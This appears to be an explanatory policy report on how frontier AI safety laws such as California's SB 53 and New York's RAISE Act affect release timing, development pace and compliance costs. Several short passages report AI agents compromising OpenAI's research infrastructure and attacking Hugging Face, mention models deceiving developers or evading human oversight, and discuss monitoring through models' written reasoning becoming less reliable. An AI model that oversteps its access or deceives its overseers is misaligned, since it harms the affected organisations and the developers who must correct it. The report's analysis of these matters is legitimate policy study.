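# How much frontier AI safety rules delay AI development

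## What the rules require and where delay can enter

Frontier AI safety rules are laws and official codes for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They require developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Some versions also require them to test a model or wait before releasing it. California passed the first such law in the United States, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has since enacted a third law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The European Union has broader duties, and the US federal government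 has a voluntary arrangement for seeing models before release.

Much of the dispute over these rules is about time. Critics say that every week a developer loses to paperwork or waiting delays the public's access to a better model by a week. The benefits delayed may be large; California's legislators listed medicine and wildfire forecasting in the opening of SB 53. Supporters answer that the rules add little to what developers already spend and delay a release by weeks at most. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that the bill already had both supporters and critics when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, and that critics warned of burdens that could inhibit innovation.

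### What counts as delay

The two sides often mean different things by "delay". Release delay is how much later a finished model reaches the public than it otherwise would. Development delay is how much later the next gain in capability arrives than it otherwise would, whether or not the public sees it.

Suppose a developer finishes a model on March 1 and plans to sell access from April 1, but a rule pushes the launch to April 22. The release delay is three weeks. The development delay is zero if the developer's engineers have been using the model since March 1 and start training its successor on schedule. If a rule instead forbids training until an official has read a plan, the public might notice nothing for a year, but development would be delayed by the time the official took, minus any time the developer would have spent waiting for chips anyway.

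Compliance cost, the third quantity, is the money and staff time that a developer spends on meeting a legal duty beyond what it would have spent without one. According to the findings at the head of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, the major developers had already made published safety frameworks an industry practice. If a company would have written its safety documents without the law, the work of writing them is not a compliance cost. Compliance cost is also separate from delay, since a developer can hire more lawyers and still launch on time, while a compulsory month of waiting may need hardly any paperwork.

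### Whom the two state laws cover

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the first. A company that has trained such a model, or begun to, is a "frontier developer". The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York originally based its tests on what a developer spent on computing, but the March amendments replaced them with California's, nearly word for word, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

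Both laws concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. The definition doesn't cover ordinary harms such as wrong or biased answers.

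### A model's life, stage by stage

A developer first plans how large the model will be, what data it will learn from, and how many chips it needs and for how long. Neither state requires the developer to file a plan for the model at this point. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, but one framework can cover all of its frontier models. California's Senate Bill 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and the ability to fully shut down the model in place before training began. The Future of Privacy Forum lists those duties among the provisions that the legislature left out when it tried again with SB 53.

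Pretraining comes next. In this first and largest stage of training, the model learns from a vast body of data. The developer must describe in its framework how it protects the unreleased model from theft, and must do what the framework describes. Neither law requires the developer to stop or delay the run. The same rules apply to later training, which makes the raw model useful through fine-tuning and rewarding good answers, but the added computation could push a smaller model over the 10^26 threshold.

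The statutes do not specify any particular test or a minimum testing time. The developer's framework must set out which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside evaluators. A developer's report on a model must state how far outside evaluators took part, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules, treats their use as optional in both California and New York. Lending an unreleased model to an evaluator does not count as deploying it, so a developer can bring in outside testers before finishing any public document.

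A developer uses a model internally before releasing it, sometimes long before. This internal deployment includes using the model to help build the next one. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages the risk of a model getting around human oversight. A large developer also sends the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months, but this does not delay work that starts between summaries. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same definition. The public report required at release is therefore not due when the developer's own engineers start using the model, which is when it can begin to speed up their research.

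At release, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report that covers basics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. The deadline in both states is "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so a developer may post the report when it opens access to the model. It may also include the contents in a system card, the technical document that leading developers commonly publish with a new model. The remaining problem is scheduling, since a launch would slip if the report, like other launch materials, were not ready. Davis Polk (2026), another law firm, advises companies to tell their product teams about the RAISE Act early because the documents have to come out alongside the model.

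Developers update their models often, and a "substantially modified" version needs a new transparency report. Each developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, which gives it some say in how many reports it writes.

### Duties outside the release schedule

Other duties apply after certain events or on set dates. Both laws require a developer to report a "critical safety incident", but California gives developers far longer to do so.

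| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for most critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Deadline where death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower rules specific to frontier AI | Yes | No; the March 2026 amendments removed them |
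| Company registration | No | Yes, with renewal at least every two years |
| Official approval before release | No | No |
| Waiting period before release | No | No |

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the four categories require harm: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model, injury or death from loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a 2026 hack involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed bill before it, called that gap a mistake.

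California's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law, and a large developer must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The statute gives these employees no power to postpone a launch, though their warnings could lead managers to do so.

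New York's registration rule sounds stricter than anything in California, but it contains no step at which an official examines a model or decides whether it may proceed. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid its share of the regulator's costs to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company rather than any one model, and lists its names, New York addresses, main owners and contact people. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had already opened, so developers can register before the law takes effect. The requirements could expand, because the regulator may ask for further information in the statement and, as Cooley points out, has broad power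 to make new rules, which its Californian counterpart lacks.

### Why neither law makes a developer wait

The version of New York's RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 came closer to setting a condition for release. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it required a yearly independent audit. The March amendments removed both provisions, according to Cooley's comparison of the two versions. California's SB 53 has neither. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch", and *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) found that nothing in Californian law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

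SB 53 was deliberately restrained. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes it as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. In its account, the state trusts companies to design and disclose their own safety practices, and equips public bodies to check the companies' claims.

The rules can also cause delay indirectly, through the developer's own promises. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, stress that the commitments in a published framework are legally binding and that a large developer can be fined for breaking them. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model with some dangerous ability until certain safeguards have passed a test. If the safeguards fail in the week before launch, releasing the model anyway would break the law,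 whereas before the rules it would only have broken a promise. The state would then have helped cause the delay, although it chose neither the test nor the threshold.

It is doubtful that this route can cause much delay, because the developer writes the framework and may rewrite it, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Neither law sets a minimum level of caution for the promises. New York's law requires them to be described "in detail", a phrase that California's text lacks, but the company still decides what to promise.

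### Four kinds of rule

Governments have enacted or proposed other rules besides SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so it helps to group the rules by how they can affect development schedules.

Disclosure rules require a developer to publish or file information, including the framework, the transparency report, the quarterly summaries and New York's registration. These rules can cause delay but don't inherently do so, because a developer can write the documents while other work continues. A yearly compliance audit also fits better here than under testing, because it happens on a fixed schedule and no particular release has to wait for it.

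Deadlines for reporting incidents after they happen have no built-in delay. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to the state, and a developer that files on time need not suspend the model or its research while the state reads the report. A company may well decide to stop after an incident, but that delay would result from the incident rather than the reporting rule.

Rules on testing before release require a developer, a government body or an outside evaluator to examine a model before the public gets it. Requiring a test could delay release even if the rule doesn't say how long the test must last. A rule may also set a minimum period. The EU's code of practice, for instance, recommends that evaluators have at least 20 business days with a model. Such a period delays release only if it lasts longer than the developer's other remaining work. California and New York have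 no rule of this kind. Illinois has gone further than either by making outside evaluation compulsory, according to CSIS.

A power to block or pause lets an authority forbid a release, withdraw a model or halt work on one. Any use of it causes delay, and the authority decides how long the delay lasts. An unused power causes no direct delay, though a developer might slow down for fear that it will be used. Examples include New York's deleted ban on unreasonably risky deployment and the federal export-control directive of June 2026 that cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

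More rules may follow. In November 2026 the California Governor's office published recommendations, not yet law, for compulsory safety standards and for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A shutdown order could withdraw a released model while research on the next one continued, but a cap on self-improvement would limit the research itself.

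## Why delaying a release is different from slowing development

Whether a rule slows AI development depends on which steps of the work have to wait for it. Both sides in the dispute, however, tend to treat any week lost to a rule as a week of lost progress. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, MichaelDickens (2026) wants far stricter rules than California's, but he also counts slower technological progress as a real downside of weak rules. The weak rules he considers range from chip export controls to whistleblower protections, and it's hard to see how protecting whistleblowers would postpone the next model.

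### The critical path

A project's critical path is the chain of steps that sets its finishing date. Suppose a developer has finished training a model and needs 30 days to prepare servers, prices and documentation for the launch. A 20-day safety test that starts at the same time has ten days of slack, so a rule could lengthen it to 30 days without delaying the launch. If the rule lengthens the test to 45 days, the launch slips by 15 days, even though the rule added 25 days of testing.

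The same reasoning applies to a series of models, where getting the chips may be the slowest step. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that over several years progress comes mainly from running AI on larger computers (Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*). Larger computers take longer to build. The research group Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's computing adds about a year to the lead time, which would push a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. A developer whose next model is waiting for a data center can take a month to test the current one without delaying the next. Developers don't always have this slack, however. Epoch AI adds that lead times most directly affect a company's total stock of chips, and that single training runs may keep growing fast even if the stock grows more slowly.

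Developers can also have to wait for safety work when no law requires it. Pachocki expects AI progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". OpenAI monitors its models largely by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer, and its evaluations indicate that this method is becoming less reliable. A developer that can't tell what its models are doing may choose to delay its next training run. A law that requires a check the developer was already waiting for adds no delay.

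### The same wait in two places

Suppose a developer takes T days to produce each model and must then wait d days before releasing it. Without the wait, the nth model would come out on day nT. The wait's effect on this schedule depends on whether the developer may start the next model while waiting.

Suppose a developer releases a model every T days, and a rule then adds a wait of d days before each release. If work on the next model continues during the wait, model n comes out on day nT + d. Every release is d days late, but releases are still T days apart, so the rate of progress is the same. If the developer can't start the next model until the wait ends, each generation takes T + d days and model n comes out on day n(T + d). The rate of progress falls to T/(T + d) of what it was. With T = 180 and d = 30, that is 180/210, or about 86%.

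| Model | Release day with no wait | Release day if work continues during the wait | Release day if the wait blocks the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 210 | 210 |
| 2 | 360 | 390 | 420 |
| 3 | 540 | 570 | 630 |
| 6 | 1,080 | 1,110 | 1,260 |

The first model is 30 days late for both developers. By the sixth model, the developer that kept working during each delay is still 30 days late, while the blocked developer is 180 days late, or one full generation behind.

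Real waits often delay the next model by only part of their length. If a wait of d days delays the next model by b days, where b is anything from zero to d, the rate is T/(T + b). With T = 180, a developer that would have spent 20 days of a 30-day wait waiting for chips anyway loses only ten days, so its rate is 180/190, or 95%. A fixed wait slows development more when generations are shorter. With T = 90, a 30-day wait that fully blocks the next model cuts the rate to 75%. Reformers have proposed waits of 14 days and of 60 to 90 days. These would cut the rate of a developer with 180-day generations to 93% and to between 75% and 67%, respectively, but only if they blocked the next model completely.

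A one-time pause, even one that stops all development, delays every later model by the same amount but does not change the rate of development afterward.

All this assumes that a developer resumes at its old pace and never makes up lost time. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an analysis of what would happen if developers paused large training runs, compares that assumption with the opposite one, in which they jump back to where they would have been without the pause. Developers can catch up to some extent because better chips and methods may become available during the wait. They are unlikely to catch up fully, because a very large run goes better for a developer that has recently done one a tenth of the size. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall somewhere between the two assumptions but doesn't know where. T/(T + d) is therefore a pessimistic estimate of how much a recurring wait slows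 development through lost time alone, and it leaves out any money or knowledge the developer loses.

Some people who want AI to slow down are explicitly asking for a change in the rate of development. Dean W. Ball signed an open letter on pacing AI development. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes him as saying that he and most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. A 30-day hold on each launch wouldn't produce that slowdown if research continued during the hold.

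### How a late release could slow the next model

A release delay can still delay development if the developer needs something from the release to build the next model. AI Impacts lists several ways AI progress leads to further progress, including through revenue, investment, access to talent and user data, but doesn't estimate how large these effects are.

Lost revenue is the most obvious way a delayed release could slow development. During a 30-day wait, however, the developer keeps selling its old model, so it loses only the extra income the new one would have brought. It loses more if customers leave for a rival and stay there. Even then, lower income slows research only if money was limiting it, and the effect would probably come late because developers commit to data centers long before the centers open.

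Users also find failures that testers miss, and their conversations can become training data. A 30-day wait delays this feedback by 30 days. That may not matter if the developer won't need it for several months, but it matters more if the developer is about to start the later stages of training its next model, when such feedback is most useful.

Fundraising and hiring depend on a developer's reputation as much as on its sales, so delaying a release could slow development by making both harder. A company can reduce this effect by showing the unreleased model to investors and recruits in private. A delay that applies to every developer also leaves their ranking unchanged, but a delay that applies to only one company could drive away its investors and researchers.

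Safety rules can slow development most directly by diverting staff and computing from it. People who can test a frontier model or secure the systems it runs on may also be able to improve the next one, and tests use chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company discovered that its AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and that it shut down and then restricted a service it used for training. For the next two and a half weeks, most of the computing in reinforcement learning experiments on its Astra models went to testing the new safety and security measures. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.) No rule required this testing, but a rule that did would use the same chips.

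### Internal deployment

The strongest reason to doubt that late releases slow development much is that developers use their own models before release. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. In April it let a small number of outside partners use the model for cyber defense but did not release it generally, according to the model's system card. Anthropic did delay internal use for 24 hours to review whether the model might damage the company's systems. If a delay like that stopped all work for one day in every 180-day model generation, progress would still continue at 99.4% of its previous rate.

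It is less certain how much a developer gains from such early access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic's staff that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average. But Anthropic also concluded that the model did not speed up research enough to compress two years of progress into one. Staff can be far more productive while the company as a whole still waits for experiments to finish.

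OpenAI's experience was similar. In a post reproduced in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its coding agent Codex, called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" and said the company had moved some of its plans forward by six months. He was promoting a product, and the plans were for things OpenAI would ship at a developer event, so the six months don't measure how much sooner the next model will arrive. By mid-August, before Astra's general release, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, according to the company's own figures. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such numbers, because the tasks that agents can't do become the new bottlenecks.

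According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also seem to have been used in-house before release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. Others pointed to commercial pressure to sell them. One participant said a company could keep the full model internal and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate it.

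A rule that restricts internal use, unlike one that only delays release, could affect research directly. Even then, a developer can move its chips to other work. On August 7, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI confined the model to research environments with higher security. Over the following week, the computing assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the computing assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been assigned about a quarter of the combined computing, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

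The figures cover one week and measure chips in use, not results, so the restriction may have slowed OpenAI's progress by more than 2%. Researchers may learn less from a week of experiments on an older model than from a week on the best one. But the figures do show that chips can stay in use when one model is restricted, so b is likely to be smaller than d even when a rule applies inside the company.

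### How rules might speed development up

Accidents delay development too. After the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents also attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and some of its other work stayed paused for longer. A rule that prevented such an accident would have avoided those pauses, so development could be faster overall even if complying took a few days.

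A rule has this benefit only if it prevents the accident. The California and New York laws set no standard for safeguards, so a company could comply fully and still lose control of its agents. The benefit is more plausible for rules that require secure test environments than for rules that require documents.

Clear rules could also save time, because a developer that knows what evidence a regulator will accept can gather it during training. If nobody can say what would be enough, the developer may finish its model and then have to wait for an answer. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, similarly suggests that a standard nobody can define precisely may act as a delay in the EU, where the bodies writing technical standards have repeatedly run late. Pachocki wants widely mandated "safety bars" that a developer must clear before it continues, but he wants them to keep AI from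 advancing faster than its safeguards, so his support isn't evidence that they would speed up development.

### Formal models of release timing

Qi imagines two identical firms, each developing one AI model and deciding when to release it. The longer a firm works on its model, the better and safer the model becomes, though with diminishing returns. The firm that releases first takes more than half the market, so each firm fears being second and both release too early. In Qi's numerical example, both release at time 0.38 (in arbitrary units), while a firm with no rival would release at 2.40 and the best time for society would be 2.64. A minimum quality standard fixes this by making both firms wait until their models are good enough. The release delay is long, and in Qi's analysis it makes society better off.

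Qi claims that a compulsory waiting period backfires. Under such a rule, a firm must declare its model finished, freeze it, and release it d days later. According to Qi, firms respond by declaring the model finished d days earlier, so the release date doesn't change and the public gets a worse model.

This doesn't follow from the paper's equations. The wait postpones a firm's income by the same d days whether it goes first or second, so it multiplies both payoffs by the same discount factor, e^(−rd), where r is the discount rate. The factor cancels when a firm compares the two payoffs, so each firm should declare its model finished exactly when it would have released it without the rule. The public then gets the same model d days later, which is an ordinary release delay. Qi says that the result needs a frozen model, and that waits may help if firms can keep improving their models in the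 meantime. But on these assumptions the result fails even if the model is frozen.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer whose new model can help both hackers and defenders. The developer chooses how many weeks defenders get the model before everyone else. Defenders need this head start because they must find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for users to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. The developer weighs the harm avoided against a fixed loss for each week of delay.

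Landolt and colleagues found that giving defenders some head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of their simulations, depending on which pair of successive models they compared. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks when attackers and defenders contested two flaws at once, and it made attacks about a fifth less frequent. The number of weeks deserves little weight because the researchers had no data on what a week of delay costs a developer. They tried a range of values and picked one at which the choice was not trivial. They also relied on a panel of AI-simulated experts to estimate the models' hacking and patching abilities.

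Neither model can show whether a release delay slows development, because each ends with a single release and so has no next generation to delay. An older paper, *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), models development as a race in which developers who skip safety precautions move faster but risk setbacks. In a short race, those who ignore safety win and leave society worse off, which is a reason to regulate, but in a long race society can sometimes do better by encouraging risk-taking than by enforcing precautions. The model assumes that precautions slow developers down, so we can't use it to estimate by how much.

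### What the evidence would have to show

The most natural way to distinguish a release delay from slower development is to compare release dates over several generations of models. One late model is weak evidence, as the first row of the table above shows. The gap between actual and expected dates should stay constant if a recurring rule delays only releases, and widen if it also slows development. The same difference would appear on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. A constant release delay would shift the line of public models to the right, while slower development would make it less steep. Both tests need a credible estimate of what would have happened without the rule, and both miss any progress that developers keep private.

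The time spent on testing is evidence of a delayed release only if the tests finished after the other launch work. It is evidence of slower development only if the tests also kept staff or chips from the next model. Cost estimates need similar context, because even inexpensive work could slow development if it took up the time of a few people the company couldn't replace.

A hold, whether a government orders it or a developer chooses it, delays only a release if the company's researchers keep using the model and the next training run begins on time. If training stops, development directly loses at most the length of the stop, and how much it loses depends on what the developer does with its chips in the meantime.

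The effect of legal uncertainty is harder to observe because a company can blame uncertainty for a decision it made for other reasons. A model that launches late in one region but on time elsewhere is evidence of a release delay in that region. To show that uncertainty slowed development, a critic would need a case in which a developer postponed, shrank or abandoned a training run because it didn't know what the law would require.

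## Cost estimates for the California and New York laws

Since SB 1047, people have argued about what frontier safety laws cost developers, but few have estimated it. There seems to be no published estimate of what a developer would spend to comply with SB 1047 or SB 53. For the RAISE Act, there is an estimated range of hours, generated by chatbots. The other figures cited in the debate are either the state's own costs or the costs of different rules.

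### What California's legislature counted

SB 1047 would probably have been the most expensive of the three for a developer. It applied to models that cost at least $100 million in computing to train. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, a developer would have had to set up governance programs before training and assess the model's risks, subject to an outside audit, before using or releasing it. The essay *SB 1047*, from the newsletter Accountable AI, argued that the major labs could manage this because they already spent billions of dollars a year developing models. That may well be right, but the labs' spending doesn't show how many people the work would have needed, or for how long.

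The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that August, covers the bill's costs to the state but gives no estimate for developers. The state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year, then $2 million a year on consultants and eight staff to handle incident reports, investigate and enforce the law. Another agency wanted $2.5 million to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the bill also proposed. The committee could not say what whistleblower cases would cost the state, but it noted that running a courtroom costs about $1,000 an hour.

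Even the committee's estimate of the state's costs was for the July version of the bill, which required developers to report incidents to the attorney general and, from 2030, to hire an outside auditor every year. Legislators then amended the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to a later California State Assembly analysis. By the time of that analysis, developers were to report incidents to the state's emergency office instead, and the final law does not require an audit.

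### The Commerce Department's reporting rule

The closest official estimate of a developer's own costs is for a proposed federal rule. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, proposed that companies report every quarter on very large computing clusters and on training runs above 10^26 operations, the threshold California and New York also use. A company would first email BIS a list of what it planned for the next six months (Federal Register, 2024). BIS would reply with questions about the company's training, security, and tests for dangerous abilities. The company would have 30 days to answer, then 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one.

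BIS estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies affected, and it thought that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds. With 15 companies, that averages 333 hours each, or about two months of one person's time, and the average would be higher with fewer companies. With five, it would be 1,000 hours each. BIS didn't break down the total in its notice, so we can't tell whether it based the figure on 15 companies.

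Trade groups objected to quarterly reporting. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, called it too heavy and asked for reports once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted yearly reports, and SIIA (2024), a software trade group, also complained about the frequency. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart 2025), an American Enterprise Institute article, reports that CCIA, the Chamber and a third group, TechNet, all considered 5,000 hours far too low. It doesn't cite an alternative figure from any of them.

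The only estimate he cites from a business comes from Peko Wan, the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who thought the rule could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Those sums are what 5,000 hours would cost at $114 to $163 an hour, which are ordinary rates for lawyers and consultants. Wan may therefore have attributed the whole industry's hours to each company. Split among 15 companies, the cost would be between $38,000 and $54,000 each.

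BIS had sent developers a compulsory survey on the same subjects in January 2024, so the companies that answered it knew how long one round had taken. A count of those hours would have been better evidence than either side's assertion.

The rule rested on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force (*What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block). BIS doesn't appear to have issued a final version of the rule, so there are no quarterly reports to check the 5,000 hours against.

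Official estimates of this kind have a poor record. Rinehart describes a 2018 review of 200 of them by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often had no standard method and relied on an analyst's personal judgment. The trade groups could be right that 5,000 hours was too low, but past errors don't support their claim, because they went in both directions.

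### Language models as compliance officers

Rinehart thought language models might produce better estimates. He told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer at a company covered by a rule, and asked each how many hours compliance would take in the first year and in each later year. He tried this on the BIS proposal and on two sets of California privacy regulations that the state had already paid economists to assess. One set requires businesses to assess the risks of processing personal information, and the other requires them to tell consumers about automated decisions and let them opt out.

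| Rule | Official first-year hours per business | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| BIS reporting | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

The models' estimates exceeded the official figures more clearly for later years than for the first year. For the first year, ChatGPT's estimate was below the official figure for BIS reporting and mostly below it for automated decisions, and Grok's BIS estimate was only 14% above. For later years, California's economists expected risk assessments to take 18 to 36 hours a year once a business had set them up, while ChatGPT's estimate was 40 to 150 hours and the other two models' estimates were 150 to 240. Rinehart concluded from these results that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs than the official sources",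 which doesn't hold for the first year. Rinehart's later summaries, that the models roughly matched the official figures for the first year and exceeded them afterward, are closer to the results.

The larger problem is that nobody knows the right answer. California's economists got their 120 hours by talking to people in the industry, and for automated decisions they relied partly on their own understanding of the rules. When a chatbot's answer differs from such a figure, both are guesses. The chatbots' answers also differed from each other, by a factor of four on the BIS rule. Rinehart took the idea from a study that gave language models interviews with 1,052 people and then measured how well the models reproduced those people's attitudes and behavior. In his own test, the models were given no interviews with compliance officers, and he had no real hours to compare with their answers. He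 acknowledges these limits, calling all the estimates "heroic" and the models' answers a "gut check".

### Where the "billions" come from

In the March 2025 article, Rinehart also warns that AI rules could cost "billions of dollars across the economy", but this figure refers to the California privacy regulations, not to frontier safety laws. A risk assessment is cheap for any one business: 120 hours at the official rate of $56.40 comes to $6,768. The total is large because the regulations could reach 52,326 businesses, which would bring the first-year cost to $354 million. A frontier safety law that covered ten companies would have to cost each of them $100 million to reach $1 billion.

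The article's ten-year totals also look wrong. Using the state's numbers, Rinehart estimates $4 billion to $7 billion for risk assessments and $18 billion to $28 billion for automated decisions. But the state's average cost for risk assessments was $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million a year after that, which adds up to at most $765 million over ten years, even before discounting. For automated decisions, the state's figures were $835 million in the first year and at most $250 million a year after that, or at most about $3.1 billion over ten years. Rinehart's upper figures are about nine times these totals.

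*The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart 2025) gives a still larger estimate, "billions to low trillions", for AB 1018, a bill that would have regulated automated systems that help decide matters such as hiring, lending, housing and health care. The bill's definitions were so broad that the State Water Board worried they would cover its Excel workbooks. Rinehart warns that his total is sure to be too high because his method includes whole industries. The costs per company may have the same problem as the March totals, since no chatbot's estimate of a developer's first-year cost exceeded $132,000, yet the highest ten-year cost for one developer is $8.3 million. AB 1018 was not a frontier safety bill, so even accurate estimates of its cost can't be applied to a frontier safety law.

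### The estimate for the RAISE Act

For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, an opinion piece published in City Journal on June 11, Rinehart (2025) asked the leading chatbots to read the RAISE Act, a frontier safety law, and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year. Rinehart described the first-year burden as roughly one full-time employee. The hourly rates in his March article range from $56.40 for a mix of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers to $395 for a contract engineer. At those rates, the first year would cost between about $60,000 and $1.1 million.

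*New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an anonymous, undated document made with Claude and shared on Claude's website, gives a narrower estimate of 2,100 to 2,800 hours initially and 1,200 to 1,600 hours a year after that. Its upper figures almost exactly match the top of Rinehart's ranges, so it is probably Claude's contribution to his exercise rather than an independent estimate.

The estimate almost certainly dates from June 3, 2025, or later, because the Claude document matches a version of the New York bill that came out that day. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced in March, had developers send their safety protocols to the attorney general and set fines as a percentage of their computing spending. A revised text from the New York State Senate, version A, came out on June 3, according to the bill history on PolicyRisk, a legislation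 tracker. It sent the protocols to the state's homeland security division instead and capped fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The Claude document has version A's recipient, fines and section numbers. Rinehart's article, however, describes the fines in the March text.

The New York State Senate replaced version A after six days, printing version B on June 9, two days before the article appeared. Both houses passed version B on June 12. It dropped the yearly outside audit, the section on employee protections, the requirement for newcomers to file a safety plan before training, and a clause that voided contract terms for escaping liability. Cooley's comparison lists the audit among the provisions that the March 2026 amendments removed, but the text that Hochul signed in December 2025 already lacked it.

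The Claude document lists hours for each duty, so we can subtract the hours for duties that legislators dropped. But its items don't add up to its stated total.

| What the figure includes | First-year hours |
|---|---|
| Total as stated | 2,100–2,800 |
| Actual sum of the items | 1,900–2,600 |
| Leaving out the audit, employee protections and pre-training plan | 1,250–1,750 |
| Leaving out contract review as well | 1,100–1,550 |

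By the document's own numbers, the bill that passed needed about 40% fewer hours than the version it assessed. The document also overstates the yearly total for later years, giving 1,200 to 1,600 hours when its items add up to 800 to 1,115, or 490 to 680 without the three dropped duties. A company that also operates in California would save less, because SB 53 has its own whistleblower rules.

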